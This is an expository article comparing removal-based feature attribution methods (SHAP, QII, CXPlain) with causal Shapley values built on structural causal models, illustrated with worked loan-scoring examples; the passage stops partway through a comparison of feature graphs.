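# Feature removal and causal models: two kinds of "causal" explanation of a model's predictions

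## Background: removing features, intervening on variables, and causal models

Feature attribution explains a machine-learning model's output by assigning each input a number for its contribution. Many methods compute this number by removal, which means withholding the input and measuring how much the output changes. Some researchers call the result causal because withholding an input resembles an experiment on the model. Others reserve the word for methods that start with a causal model of the inputs, which is a set of assumptions about which inputs cause which others.

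The two kinds of explanation can disagree about a single prediction. Suppose a bank scores loan applications with a program that has two inputs, whether the applicant has a steady job and whether they have adequate savings. The program's formula uses only savings. It returns 0.9 for adequate savings and 0.3 for low savings, and the bank lends at 0.5 and above. An applicant with no job and low savings is refused a loan and asks how much the missing job counted. One tool, of a type often called "interventional", swaps in the job status of other applicants. The output never changes, so the tool gives the missing job a score of 0. A second tool, based on the assumption that steady work lets people build up savings, gives the missing job −0.09 and the low savings −0.21. These add up to the difference between this applicant's score of 0.3 and the average score of 0.6.

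Neither tool has made an arithmetical mistake. The numbers part at the point where each tool takes a feature away.

### Models, features and attributions

A model here is a function f that takes a list of d features, x = (x₁, …, x_d), and returns a number f(x). A feature might be age, income or the brightness of one pixel, and the output might be a probability or a price. An attribution is a number φᵢ that represents the contribution of feature i. Local methods explain one prediction, and global methods explain a model's behaviour over a whole dataset.

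Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, distinguish attribution from what they call a causal feature effect, the change in the prediction under an outside intervention on the feature. They also cite Krishna and colleagues, who compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found that the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Sarpong and Commey trace much of this disagreement to mathematical choices that users rarely see.

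### Why a feature cannot simply be left out

Most models cannot run with a feature missing, so we usually cannot test a feature by simply leaving it out. A function of two arguments is undefined when given only one. The bank's program, for example, needs an entry in the savings field. If a clerk leaves the field blank, the program either stops or treats the blank as some particular entry.

Every removal method needs a substitute for the model f that works with any subset of the features. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) set two conditions on this substitute. It must agree with f when all the features are present, and its output must not depend on the values of absent features. Some popular techniques fail the second condition. For example, blurring part of a photograph leaves large shapes such as mountains recognisable, so the blurred image still contains information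 the method was supposed to remove.

Covert and colleagues show that 26 existing methods can be described by three choices. The first is how to remove features, for instance by setting them to zero, greying out pixels, averaging over substitute values, or training a separate model for every subset of features. The second is which behaviour of the model to measure, such as the prediction itself, its error against the true label, or the average error over a dataset. The third is how to summarise the results, since d features have 2^d subsets, and 20 features already give more than a million, too many to read individually. Some methods remove one feature at a time and ignore the other subsets, some take a weighted average over all subsets, and some search for a small set of features that keeps the output high.

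| Method | How it removes | What it measures | How it summarises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Sets features to zero | One prediction | Removes one feature (or patch) at a time |
| Permutation test | Draws values from the data, ignoring the other features | Error over a dataset | Removes one feature at a time |
| KernelSHAP | Draws values from the data, ignoring the other features | One prediction | Shapley value |
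| SAGE | Draws values that fit the features it keeps | Error over a dataset | Shapley value |
| Extremal Perturbations | Blurs the image | One prediction | Picks a small set of features |

The choices are independent, and Covert and colleagues recombined them to build and compare more than 60 new methods. The first two choices together determine a value function v(S), the measured behaviour when the model has only the features in the set S. The argument over the word "causal" is mostly about the first choice.

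### Three ways of removing a feature

Write x_S for the values of the features that the method keeps, and R for the rest, the features it drops. The simplest rule puts a fixed reference value r in place of each dropped feature:

v(S) = f(x_S, r_R)

Marginal removal replaces the dropped features with draws from their distribution in the data and averages the outputs. The draws ignore the values of the kept features:

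v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R)]

Conditional removal also averages over draws, but only over cases that match the kept features:

v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

Suppose that half of the bank's applicants have a steady job, that 80% of those with a job have adequate savings, and that 20% of those without one do. If we remove the refused applicant's savings and keep the job status, the score depends on the method of removal. Replacing savings with the fixed value "adequate" raises the score to 0.9. Replacing them with "low" leaves it at 0.3, so the explanation would attribute none of the refusal to low savings, even though they alone produced it. Marginal removal draws from all applicants, half of whom have adequate savings, and gives 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.60. Conditional removal draws only from applicants without a job and gives 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42.

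In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), Chen, Janizek and colleagues use the common names for the last two rules, "interventional" for marginal removal and "observational" for conditional removal. They write marginal removal with the do() notation of causal inference because this kind of removal breaks the dependence between kept and dropped features. Researchers disagree about whether that is enough to make a method causal.

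The two rules give the same scores when the features are independent, but when features are correlated, one rule can give credit to a feature that the other scores at zero. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income ratio, blood pressure and waist circumference, using US health survey data on 25,535 people. They left body mass index out of the model. Marginal removal gave body mass index a score of zero, while conditional removal gave it a share of the credit because it is correlated with features the model uses.

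### The Shapley value

The most common summary comes from game theory. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a fair way of dividing the proceeds of a joint project among its members, and SHAP, one of the most widely used explanation methods, applies it to features. Add the features one at a time, in some order, and record how much v changes when feature i arrives. The Shapley value is the average of that change over all possible orders:

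φᵢ = (1/d!) × Σ [v(features before i, plus i) − v(features before i)]

where the sum runs over all d! orders.

With two features there are only two orders. Take the refused applicant and conditional removal. With no features known, v is the average score, 0.60. With the job status alone it is 0.42, with the savings alone 0.30, and with both 0.30. If the job comes first, its arrival changes v by 0.42 − 0.60 = −0.18. If it comes second, the change is 0.30 − 0.30 = 0. The average is −0.09. For savings the changes are −0.12 and −0.30, and the average is −0.21. The other removal rules give different results for the same program and the same applicant:

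| Removal rule | v(nothing) | v(job) | v(savings) | v(both) | Score of job | Score of savings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed value ("adequate") | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | −0.60 |
| Marginal | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | −0.30 |
| Conditional | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.30 | −0.09 | −0.21 |

Shapley values are attractive because they add up to v(all features) − v(no features), give the same score to two features that make the same contribution to every set, and give zero to a feature that never changes v. These guarantees are about v, not f. The bank's formula does not use the job, but the job changes v under conditional removal, so it is not guaranteed a score of zero. The fairness of Shapley values is therefore not a reason to choose one removal rule over another.

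For a linear model with marginal removal, each feature's score is φᵢ = βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), its coefficient times the difference between its value and its mean. In an example from Chen and colleagues, the model is x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃, every feature has mean zero, and the input is (1, 1, 1), so the scores are 1, 2 and 3. Conditional removal gives the same scores when the features are independent, but splits credit among features that are correlated.

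### Structural causal models and do()

Nothing so far has referred to what causes what. The proportions in the loan case record that jobs and savings go together. They do not record why. A structural causal model (SCM) adds that information. It has one equation per variable, which gives the variable's value as a function of its direct causes and of random noise. For the bank's applicants it might read:

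job ← noise
savings ← g(job, noise)
score ← f(savings)

The arrows show that these equations run in only one direction, from cause to effect. *A Brief Introduction to Causal Inference in Machine Learning* (Cho, 2024) gives the example of pushing a book across a desk. Changing the force changes where the book ends up, but moving the book doesn't change the force. Drawing an arrow from each cause to its direct effects turns the equations into a graph. The part that connects the model's inputs to one another is the feature graph, which here has a single arrow, from job to savings.

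In this framework, an intervention is a change to the equations. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2026), in *Causal Inference*, describe do(A = a) as replacing the equation for A with the constant a and leaving every other equation unchanged. They warn that the other equations may not, in fact, stay unchanged. For example, giving patients a treatment may also alter how they report their symptoms.

In the loan model, do(job = none) does not change the savings equation, so only 20% of people would have adequate savings, and the expected score would be 0.42, the same as under conditional removal. If the arrow ran the other way, so that savings helped people find steady work, perhaps by paying for training, then taking away someone's job would not change their savings. The expected score would be 0.60, as under marginal removal. Both models fit the same table of applicants. The second tool in the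 opening example computed a causal Shapley value, also known as the do-Shapley value, which *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) defines as a Shapley value whose v(S) comes from do(). The tool's result of −0.09 therefore depends on the direction of the arrow between job and savings.

### When observing and intervening give different answers

The standard reason why E[Y | X = x] and E[Y | do(X = x)] differ is confounding, where a third variable causes both X and Y. In Wang and colleagues' example, motivated people are more likely to enrol in a job-training programme and would also be more likely to find work without it. Comparing participants with non-participants therefore mixes the effect of the programme with the effect of motivation.

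In a numerical version of the bank example, Y is now whether a borrower repays, rather than the program's score. X is whether the borrower has adequate savings, and W is whether the borrower has well-off relatives. Half of the borrowers have well-off relatives. Of these, 80% have adequate savings, compared with 20% of the others. The probability of repayment is 0.5, plus 0.1 if the borrower has adequate savings, plus 0.3 if the borrower has well-off relatives.

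Among borrowers who have adequate savings, 80% have well-off relatives, so

E[Y | X = 1] = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.84.

If the bank gave everyone adequate savings, only half of them would have well-off relatives, as before, so

E[Y | do(X = 1)] = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.75.

The corresponding figures for low savings are 0.56 and 0.65. The repayment rate is 28 percentage points higher among borrowers with savings, but giving borrowers savings would raise it by only 10 points. The two calculations use the same repayment rates and differ only in the weights. Conditioning on savings weights the relatives by their frequency among savers, while do() weights them by their frequency in the population.

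In the extreme case, X has no effect on Y. Suppose X and Y both copy a coin that lands heads with probability p. If we observe X = 1, we know that Y = 1, but if we set X to 1, the probability that Y = 1 is still p. *A cubical formalisation of topos causal models* (2026) includes a computer-checked proof that these two probabilities of Y = 1 differ in this model.

Mediators and colliders, like confounders, can make a feature's importance for prediction differ from the effect of changing it. A mediator lies on the path from a cause to its effect, and a collider is a common effect of two variables. Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026), in *FADO*, simulated data from five small causal graphs, trained a standard tree-based predictor on each, and compared the SHAP importance of selected features with the true effect of changing them on the outcome. A direct cause and a mediator had both high SHAP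 importance and large effects. A collider and a consequence of the outcome also had high SHAP importance, although changing them would not affect the outcome. A cause that worked entirely through a mediator had a real effect but low SHAP importance, because it adds little for a predictor that already has the mediator. In the confounded graph, the feature had no effect on the outcome, and it had no SHAP importance because the predictor also had access to the common cause. These are effects on the outcome in the simulated world, so a method that aims only to explain the predictor has not necessarily failed when its scores differ from them.

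### Total, direct and indirect effects

A cause can reach its effect along several paths. The total effect of X on Y is the whole change in Y when someone sets X to a new value and everything downstream responds. The direct effect is the part that does not pass through other variables in the model, and the indirect effect is the part that does. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, describes a birth-control pill suspected of causing blood clots. The pill may promote clots directly, but it also prevents pregnancies, which promote clots too. If so, the direct effect is harmful, the indirect effect is protective, and the total effect depends on how likely the women in question are to become pregnant.

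In the loan case, with the arrow from job to savings, moving everyone from no job to a steady job raises the expected score from 0.42 to 0.78, a total effect of 0.36. The direct effect is zero because the formula does not contain the job, so the whole effect is indirect.

Measuring the direct effect of X requires holding the mediators fixed, and Pearl distinguishes two ways to do this. For a controlled direct effect, the analyst chooses the level at which to hold them. For a natural direct effect, they are held at the level they would have had without the change in X. For example, suppose a drug works only together with aspirin, and a patient takes aspirin only when on the drug. The natural direct effect of the drug is zero, because the patient would take no aspirin without it, but the controlled direct effect is nonzero when aspirin is held at a positive dose.

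In lending, the distinction between direct and indirect paths matters legally. Pearl points out that US courts in employment cases ask whether the employer would have acted the same way if the person's race or sex had been different and everything else the same, which is a question about a direct effect. *Decomposing Discrimination* (2026) draws a corresponding causal graph for credit decisions. One path runs directly from the protected characteristic to the decision and represents possible direct discrimination. Another runs through financial features, such as the debt-to-income ratio, and represents structural inequality. Unmeasured factors complicate the graph because they can affect both the applicant's finances and the decision.

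A variable can also have a direct effect when its total effect is zero. Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, imagine a bank that checks the credit scores of men only and rejects everyone else. Alice, who has bad credit, applies and is refused. If Alice had been a man, the bank would have checked her credit and still refused, so the total effect of gender in this case is zero. But if we hold fixed the fact that Alice never failed a credit check, a man in the same position would get the loan, so the direct effect is not zero. On this analysis, the refusal was due to gender and not to her credit score, which the bank never checked.

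SHAP splits the blame about evenly between "female" and "bad credit". In each order that the Shapley formula averages over, whichever feature comes first already brings the chance of a loan to zero, so the other adds nothing. Replacing ordinary removal with do() doesn't change the split, because neither feature affects the other. The causal analysis reaches a different verdict because it includes the credit check as a variable, which is not one of the inputs that SHAP scores.

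## The view that removal is already a causal method

In the loan example, the first tool scored the missing job by swapping in other applicants' job status. Several researchers regard such a swap as a causal experiment that needs no further assumptions about the world. They argue that a program's inputs cause its output, so if an auditor with access to the program changes an input and the output then changes, the new input caused the change. The auditor can set every input this way without a feature graph, because how people come to have jobs or savings doesn't affect how the program processes the entries on the form.

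### The program as the subject of the experiment

Covert and colleagues, who sorted removal methods by three choices, treat explaining a prediction as answering a causal question, "what makes the model behave this way?" Every feature is a possible cause, several may act together, and an explanation should show how much each one influences the prediction. They separate this question from whether a feature causes the real outcome, which is hard to establish from observational data. For example, if a lender's model relies heavily on postcodes, overwriting the postcode on an application measures how the entry affects the score, but doesn't show whether moving house would make anyone more likely to repay.

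Covert and colleagues connect removal with John Stuart Mill's method of difference, a much older way of finding causes. The method compares two situations that are alike in every respect but one. If an outcome occurs in only one of them, the difference is the cause, or part of it. People do the same in imagination when they take one event out of a story, such as a driver's last drink before a crash, and ask whether the ending would have been the same. Psychologists call this a subtractive counterfactual. Covert and colleagues think this way of reasoning explains why so many computer scientists arrived at removal without drawing on psychology.

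They also compare removal with another kind of counterfactual explanation, which changes a few features until the decision flips ("with adequate savings, you would have received the loan"). Each such explanation shows only one way to get a different decision, so a user would need many of them to learn how much every feature matters. Shapley values condense many subtractions into one number per feature.

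A program suits Mill's method unusually well because an auditor can run the same application through it twice, changing one entry, and know that nothing else differed. A medical researcher cannot observe the same patient at the same moment both with and without a drug, and so has to compare groups that random assignment has made similar.

Mill's method requires that only one thing differ, and not every kind of removal meets that requirement, although Covert and colleagues apply the method to removal in general. For the refused applicant, conditional removal gives a v of 0.60 with no features known and 0.42 with only the job status known. Between these figures, the job entry changes, and so does the group that supplies the savings entries, which shrinks from all applicants to those without a job. The program doesn't use the job entry, so the whole drop comes from the savings entries. Under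 marginal removal, all applicants supply the savings entries both times, and v stays at 0.60. Mill's method therefore supports marginal removal and removal by a fixed value, but not conditional removal. Covert and colleagues favour conditional removal on other grounds, but they accept that a rule based on a causal analysis of the model may better serve users who want to know the model's mechanism.

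### Quantitative input influence

The causal reading of removal is older than SHAP. In *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, Datta, Sen and Zick (2016) imagined a program that helps a moving company hire. Its inputs include gender and the ability to lift heavy weights, and men in the data can lift more on average. Both inputs correlate with the hiring decisions, so correlation can't show which of them the program uses. The answer could matter in court, because an employer who selects for lifting ability may be able to plead business necessity.

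An analyst finds that the program approves 20% of the women. The analyst overwrites every woman's gender with a random value, and the number of women approved stays the same. Random values for lifting ability raise women's hiring by 20%. Datta and colleagues conclude that gender did not cause the program's decisions about these women, although the two were strongly correlated. Their general measure of influence is

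influence of input i = Q(X) − Q(X₋ᵢUᵢ)

where X stands for the original inputs, and X₋ᵢUᵢ for the same inputs with input i replaced by an independent draw from its own distribution. Q is whatever quantity the analyst cares about, here the share of women approved. It could also be the decision about one person, or the gap between the approval rates of two groups. With the gap as Q, a high influence exposes a proxy, meaning an input that is associated with group membership and also produces part of the gap. An auditor can find proxies in this way even if gender itself is not among the inputs.

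Changing one input at a time can miss an influence. Suppose a program approves only people who are old and have a high income. If a young person with a low income applies, changing only their age or only their income won't get them approved. Datta and colleagues found the same pattern in a program trained to predict whether people earn more than $50,000 a year. For more than half of the 19,537 people they examined, no single input had any influence on the result.

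They therefore also overwrite whole sets of inputs, and use the Shapley value to average what each input adds to the influence of a set. They draw the values for a set jointly, which preserves the correlations within it, although Covert and colleagues list the method as drawing each input separately. The method is marginal removal with a Shapley summary, and it was published a year before the paper that introduced SHAP.

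The random draw is only one possible contrast, and Datta and colleagues choose the contrast to suit the question. If an applicant asks why a program treated them differently from another particular person, the natural replacement values are that person's. An effect is always the difference between two settings, which is why the refused applicant's low savings scored −0.60 against the fixed value "adequate" and −0.30 against the average applicant.

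Later work extended the causal interpretation to the permutation test, one of the oldest removal methods. *Supervising Feature Influence* (2018) uses an averaged form of the measure as its "causal influence measure", which is the proportion of cases in which randomly replacing an input changes the classification. The paper groups this measure with the permutation test, since both compare the model's results on real inputs with its results after a change to one feature.

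### Separating features from inputs

Datta and colleagues argued from the design of an experiment, while *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) derived the same rule from Pearl's do(). The paper credits Datta and colleagues with having had all the ideas, at least implicitly. It criticizes the theory behind SHAP. The original SHAP paper defined v(S) by conditional removal but, because this is hard to compute, approximated it by marginal removal, assuming that features are independent. Other researchers then tried to improve SHAP by estimating the conditional version more accurately. Janzing and colleagues objected that marginal removal had been the right choice all along, and that these changes moved the software away from it.

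The derivation starts by splitting each feature into two variables. X̃ⱼ is the real feature, such as whether a person has a job, and Xⱼ is the input the program receives, such as the job entry on the form. In ordinary use, Xⱼ is a copy of X̃ⱼ. The output Y is the number the program returns, not a fact about the person.

The causal graph then has an arrow from each real feature to its own input and from each input to the output. The real features may be related in any way. Steady work may lead to savings, savings may lead to steady work, or well-off relatives may help with both. But no arrow runs from one input to another, because filling in the job field doesn't change the savings field.

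Now suppose that an auditor sets the inputs in S to the values x_S. This cuts the arrows that ran into those inputs from the real features, and changes nothing else. The remaining inputs, X_R, still copy the real features of whoever is applying. They keep their usual joint distribution, including any correlations among themselves, and the values x_S have no influence on them. Averaging the output over that distribution gives

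E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_R)]

and the right-hand side is marginal removal.

In the bank's case, setting the job entry to "none" on every application gives an average score of 0.60, because half of all applicants have adequate savings whatever the form says about their jobs. The earlier calculation that gave 0.42 set people's actual job status and relied on an arrow from jobs to savings. Both figures are correct values of a do() expression, but only the intervention on people's actual jobs requires a feature graph. For the intervention on the form, Janzing and colleagues need only to know that a program's inputs cause its output.

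Datta and colleagues say the analyst intervenes on the dropped inputs by randomising them, while Janzing and colleagues apply do() to the kept inputs, which the analyst fixes at the applicant's values. The calculation is the same either way. In slides on causal Shapley values, Bucur (2025) lists this rule as the first idea for bringing causality into Shapley values, followed by others that also account for how features affect one another.

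### A feature that the program ignores

Janzing and colleagues illustrate the difference with a program that takes two features and returns the first, so f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. In the data, each feature is 0 or 1 equally often, and the two features are always equal. The output for the input (1, 1) is 1 and the average output is 0.5, so there is a difference of 0.5 to divide between the features.

With conditional removal, adding the second feature before the first raises v from 0.5 to 1, because x₂ = 1 implies x₁ = 1. Adding it after the first doesn't change v, so its Shapley value is the average of 0.5 and 0, or 0.25. With marginal removal, setting the second input to 1 leaves the first to vary as before, so v stays at 0.5 and the second feature's Shapley value is 0.

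| Removal rule | v(nothing) | v(first) | v(second) | v(both) | Score of first feature | Score of second feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Marginal | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

Changing the second input never alters this program's output, yet conditional removal scores it as highly as the only input that affects the output. Better estimation wouldn't help, since the table uses the exact distribution. If an explanation is supposed to identify what makes the program behave as it does, a score of 0.25 for the second feature is wrong. Marginal removal gets the right answer by running the program on pairs such as (1, 0), which never occur in the data.

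Another objection applies to both marginal and conditional removal. Sundararajan and Najmi pointed out that two features can get different scores even when a program treats them identically. Suppose a program adds two independent features, each equal to 1 or 2, and the first equals 2 for 90% of people and the second for 50%. For the input (2, 2), the first feature gets a score of 0.1 and the second 0.5. Sundararajan and Najmi thought this violated the principle that symmetric features should receive equal credit. Janzing and colleagues consider the result sensible, because the explanation is meant to account for the difference between this output and the average, and a value that nearly everyone shares accounts for little of that difference.

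Their answer is sound, but it shows that the score depends on the population as well as the model, which the phrase "causality of the model" can obscure. The score measures the effect of having this value instead of one typical of the population. If the bank kept the same program but attracted richer applicants, the refused applicant's low savings would receive a larger negative score.

### The tests on linear models

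Janzing and colleagues also compared the two rules numerically. They used linear models because these have an obvious candidate for the correct attribution, which is each feature's coefficient times its distance from the mean.

The first test had three correlated features drawn from a Gaussian distribution. One coefficient was zero, and the other two were random. Janzing and colleagues repeated the test 1,000 times with new coefficients, correlations and input each time. A second version had ten features, three with a coefficient of zero. In both versions the marginal scores came closer to the target than the conditional scores did, and they were most precise for the features the model didn't use.

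The third test used 10,299 records of smartphone sensor readings, each with 561 features, collected while people did various activities. In each of 1,000 runs, Janzing and colleagues picked four features at random, trained a linear model to predict one of them from the other three, and explained its output for a random record. The model did not need to predict well, because they could read its coefficients either way. They again report that marginal removal did better.

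These results can't settle which rule is right, because for a linear model the target is the same as the marginal Shapley value. Any error in the marginal scores comes from estimating them with a limited sample, while the error in the conditional scores comes mostly from the difference between the two definitions. In the smartphone test, some of it also comes from estimating the conditional distribution inaccurately. A supporter of conditional removal could reverse the result by making the conditional scores the target.

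The target has some independent appeal, since someone who knew a linear model's coefficients but had never heard of Shapley values might well explain the model this way. But that person would already have decided to explain the program's formula and leave out the correlations among its inputs. The argument therefore depends on the derivation and the two-feature example, which establish that marginal removal gives the effect of setting a program's inputs.

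### CXPlain and Granger causality

Schwab and Karlen (2019), in *CXPlain*, call their well-known removal method causal under a different definition, which they took from the economist Clive Granger. Granger (1969), in *Investigating Causal Relations by Econometric Models and Cross-spectral Methods*, studied series of measurements over time, such as prices and wages. Under his definition, one series causes another if we can predict the second better from all available information than from the same information without the first series. For example, past wages would cause present prices if leaving out past wages made the best forecast of prices less accurate.

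Schwab and Karlen say the definition assumes that the available variables include everything relevant and that the cause comes before the effect. Granger warned that omitting a common cause of two series can make one look like a cause of the other. Schwab and Karlen acknowledge that observational data cannot, in general, verify the two assumptions. They argue that a program meets both, because its inputs come before its output as a matter of mathematics, and because on deterministic hardware and software only the inputs can influence the output.

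To score feature i, CXPlain runs the model once on the full input and once with feature i masked, which usually means replaced by zero or by its mean. It then compares both outputs with the true label y, using the model's own measure of error, L:

Δεᵢ = L(y, output without i) − L(y, output with i)

Schwab and Karlen define this fall in error as the degree to which feature i "causally contributed to the predictive model's output". They divide each Δεᵢ by the sum over all features to get that feature's share. The true label is often unknown when someone wants an explanation, so they train a second model to estimate the shares from the input alone. Preparing its training data takes p + 1 runs of the original model per example, where p is the number of features, but once trained it produces explanations quickly.

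The formula does not measure what the definition describes. Suppose that the error is the squared difference from the label, and that a feature moves the prediction from 0.4 to 0.6. If the label is 0.5, the error is 0.01 without the feature and 0.01 with it, so the feature scores 0 despite having raised the output by half. Other labels give other scores:

| True label | Error without the feature | Error with the feature | Score before normalisation |
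|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.04 | −0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.04 |

The program, the input and the change in the output are the same in every row. Only the label differs, and the program never receives it. A score that depends on the label therefore cannot measure how much a feature caused the output. The argument that programs satisfy Granger's first assumption fails here too, because the error depends on the label, even though only the inputs influence the output. The negative score in the first row is also a problem, because the scores can be shares between 0 and 1 only if none is negative.

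Among their limitations, Schwab and Karlen make the narrower claim that the scores are causal only in the sense that a feature caused an improvement in the model's predictive performance, and they rule out any conclusion about causes in the real world. This claim is defensible, because masking an input with the label held fixed does change the error. Δεᵢ is the size of that change, so it measures an effect on accuracy. *Granger-causal Attentive Mixtures of Experts* (Schwab, Miladinovic and Karlen, 2018), which introduced the forerunner of CXPlain, had already distinguished Shapley values, which measure a contribution to the output, from its own score, which measures a contribution to reducing the error. Its method needs much less computation because it leaves out one feature at a time instead of every subset, although the paper attributes the saving to this "subtle change in definition".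 Shapley values can also be computed for the error, and Covert and colleagues list methods that do this, such as SAGE.

The distinction often makes little difference for accurate classifiers. A common measure of their error is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gives to the true class. If a two-class model is right, a feature that strengthens its prediction also lowers the error, so the two kinds of score agree in sign. If the model is wrong, the features that pushed it towards the mistake raised the error, so their error-based scores are negative. A user who asks why the model made that mistake would find these features at the bottom of a list ranked by error-based score.

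Schwab and Karlen's experiments were very unlikely to reveal the problem. They trained one model to tell handwritten eights from threes, with 99.85% accuracy, and another to tell gorillas from zebras, with 96.73% accuracy. For 100 test images in each case, they masked the pixels that each explanation method ranked highest and measured how much the model's confidence changed. CXPlain was competitive with the best rival method on the digits and beat every rival on the animals. Its success on this measure of change in output suggests that the two kinds of score pick out similar pixels when a model is nearly always right. The experiments provide no evidence about models that predict quantities such as prices, where a feature can push the prediction past the true value.

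### What Granger's definition would imply for a program

CXPlain also differs from Granger in how it leaves a feature out. Granger compares the best possible forecast made using a series with the best possible forecast made without it, whereas CXPlain keeps one fixed model and overwrites one of its inputs. CXPlain's forerunner was closer to Granger's definition because it trained additional networks to predict the label with and without the information from each feature.

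The departure is an advantage. When the two features are always equal, we can predict the output of the program that returns x₁ perfectly from x₂ alone, so also knowing x₁ does not improve the prediction. By a literal reading of Granger's definition, x₁ is then not a cause of the output, even though the program uses nothing else. Granger recognised that the definition could produce "apparently silly answers". In one of Granger's examples, two series carry equal information about the real cause of a third. Either series counts as a cause if the analysis omits the other, but neither does if it includes both. Granger's remedy was to widen the set of variables until it includes the real cause, but that does not help here because the real cause, x₁, is already in the set.

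CXPlain gives a better answer. When both features and the label equal 1, replacing x₁ with 0 changes the output from 1 to 0 and produces a squared error of 1, while replacing x₂ with 0 changes nothing. The method finds the feature that the program uses because it overwrites an entry and runs the same program again, which is the intervention that Janzing and colleagues describe with do(). Its claim to be causal therefore depends on their argument, and Granger's definition would have undermined it. Granger also wrote that his theory is "not relevant for nonstochastic variables", which fits poorly with an argument that relies on the program being deterministic.

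Like other methods that mask one feature at a time, CXPlain can miss joint effects, the problem that led Datta and colleagues to overwrite sets of features. If a decision would change only when two features change together, masking either one alone has no effect, and both score 0.

### "Interventional" in current usage

This view's terminology has become standard. In *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models*, Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) study how far adding a few unlabelled cases can shift SHAP scores for decision trees. They call marginal removal "interventional" and write it as an expectation given do(X_S = x_S), to emphasise that the kept features are "intervened on rather than conditioned on". Chen and colleagues used the same notation in 2020.

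This shorthand leaves out a step that the derivation depends on. Janzing and colleagues used one symbol for the real feature and another for the program's input, and applied do() only to the input. Zhu and colleagues use a single symbol, X, for both. Their equation is correct if X stands for the entries on the form. But a reader who takes X to stand for people's real circumstances would expect do(job = none) to lower some applicants' savings, and would compute 0.42 instead of the formula's 0.60.

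Sarpong and Commey also label marginal removal "interventional" and say that it corresponds to a hard intervention, meaning one that fixes a variable's value. In the same survey, they warn that most attribution methods compute associations, which become causal only under assumptions about how the data arose, and that few studies state these assumptions. The two claims are compatible if features are separated from inputs, as Janzing and colleagues do. Fixing an input, such as an entry on a form, requires no assumptions about how the data arose, but a claim about what would happen if the applicant found a job requires many.

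## The view that a causal explanation needs a causal model of the features

Marginal removal overwrites the job entry on a form but leaves the savings entry as it was. If the applicant really found a job, their savings might grow too, and the program would then receive two new entries instead of one. In *Causal Shapley Values*, Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020) argue that an explanation should count both changes.

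As a result, a root cause that affects the prediction only through other features scores zero. Heskes and colleagues give genetic markers as an example where this differs sharply from how people attribute causes.

They do not dispute the derivation by Janzing and colleagues, and they also define v with do(), but they decline to separate the real features from the program's inputs.

### The causal Shapley value

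The value function of Heskes and colleagues is

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)]

Someone sets the real features in S to the values in this case, the features downstream respond, and v(S) is the model's average output. The method still explains f, the model. The feature graph matters only because it determines the values of the dropped features. If the graph is complete and has no hidden common causes, their distribution is

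P(X_R | do(X_S = x_S)) = Π P(Xⱼ | direct causes of Xⱼ)

where the product runs over the dropped features, and any direct cause that belongs to S has its set value. In practice, a computer draws the dropped features one at a time, causes before effects. Setting an effect never alters its causes. Conditional removal lacks this restriction, because it treats an effect as evidence about its causes.

For the program that returns the first of two features that are always equal, conditional removal gave the unused second feature 0.25, which Janzing and colleagues considered wrong. The second feature's causal Shapley value is 0.25 if it causes the first, and 0 if the first causes it or a hidden variable causes both. On this view, a feature that the program ignores can deserve credit, but only if changing it would change a feature the program uses.

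### Splitting a score into direct and indirect parts

Take one order of adding the features. Let S be the features that come before feature i, and T those that come after it. Two things happen when i arrives. The model receives the value xᵢ instead of a random draw, and the features in T may respond to the new setting. The total change in v is

E[f(x_S, xᵢ, X_T) | do(X_S = x_S, Xᵢ = xᵢ)] − E[f(x_S, Xᵢ, X_T) | do(X_S = x_S)]

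To separate the two changes, Heskes and colleagues insert a halfway point,

h = E[f(x_S, xᵢ, X_T) | do(X_S = x_S)]

Here the model already receives xᵢ, but the features in T still have the distribution they would have without an intervention on Xᵢ. The direct effect is h minus the second term above, and the indirect effect is the first term minus h. They add up to the total effect, and averaging each over all feature orders splits the Shapley value into a direct and an indirect part.

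Under marginal removal, the features in T have the same distribution before and after someone sets Xᵢ, so the first term equals h and the indirect effect is zero in every order. In the loan case, with an arrow from job to savings, the missing job's score of −0.09 is entirely an indirect effect.

### One prediction, several feature graphs

Heskes and colleagues compare the methods on a linear model that ignores its first feature. Suppose f = 2·x₂, both features have mean zero, and E[X₂ | x₁] = 0.5·x₁. The average prediction is then 0. For the input x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 3, the prediction is 6, so the two features' scores must add up to 6.

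Three of the four values of v are the same under every rule. With nothing known, v is 0. With x₂ known, or both features known, it is 2 × 3 = 6. The rules can differ only in v(x₁), which is twice the mean of X₂ after x₁ has been fixed at 2:

- Marginal removal ignores x₁, so the mean of X₂ stays at 0 and v(x₁) = 0.
- Conditional removal uses the mean of X₂ among cases with x₁ = 2, which is 0.5 × 2 = 1, so v(x₁) = 2.
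- Under do(X₁ = 2), the mean of X₂ rises to 1 if X₁ causes X₂, and v(x₁) = 2. If X₂ causes X₁, or a hidden cause drives both, setting X₁ does nothing to X₂ and v(x₁) = 0.

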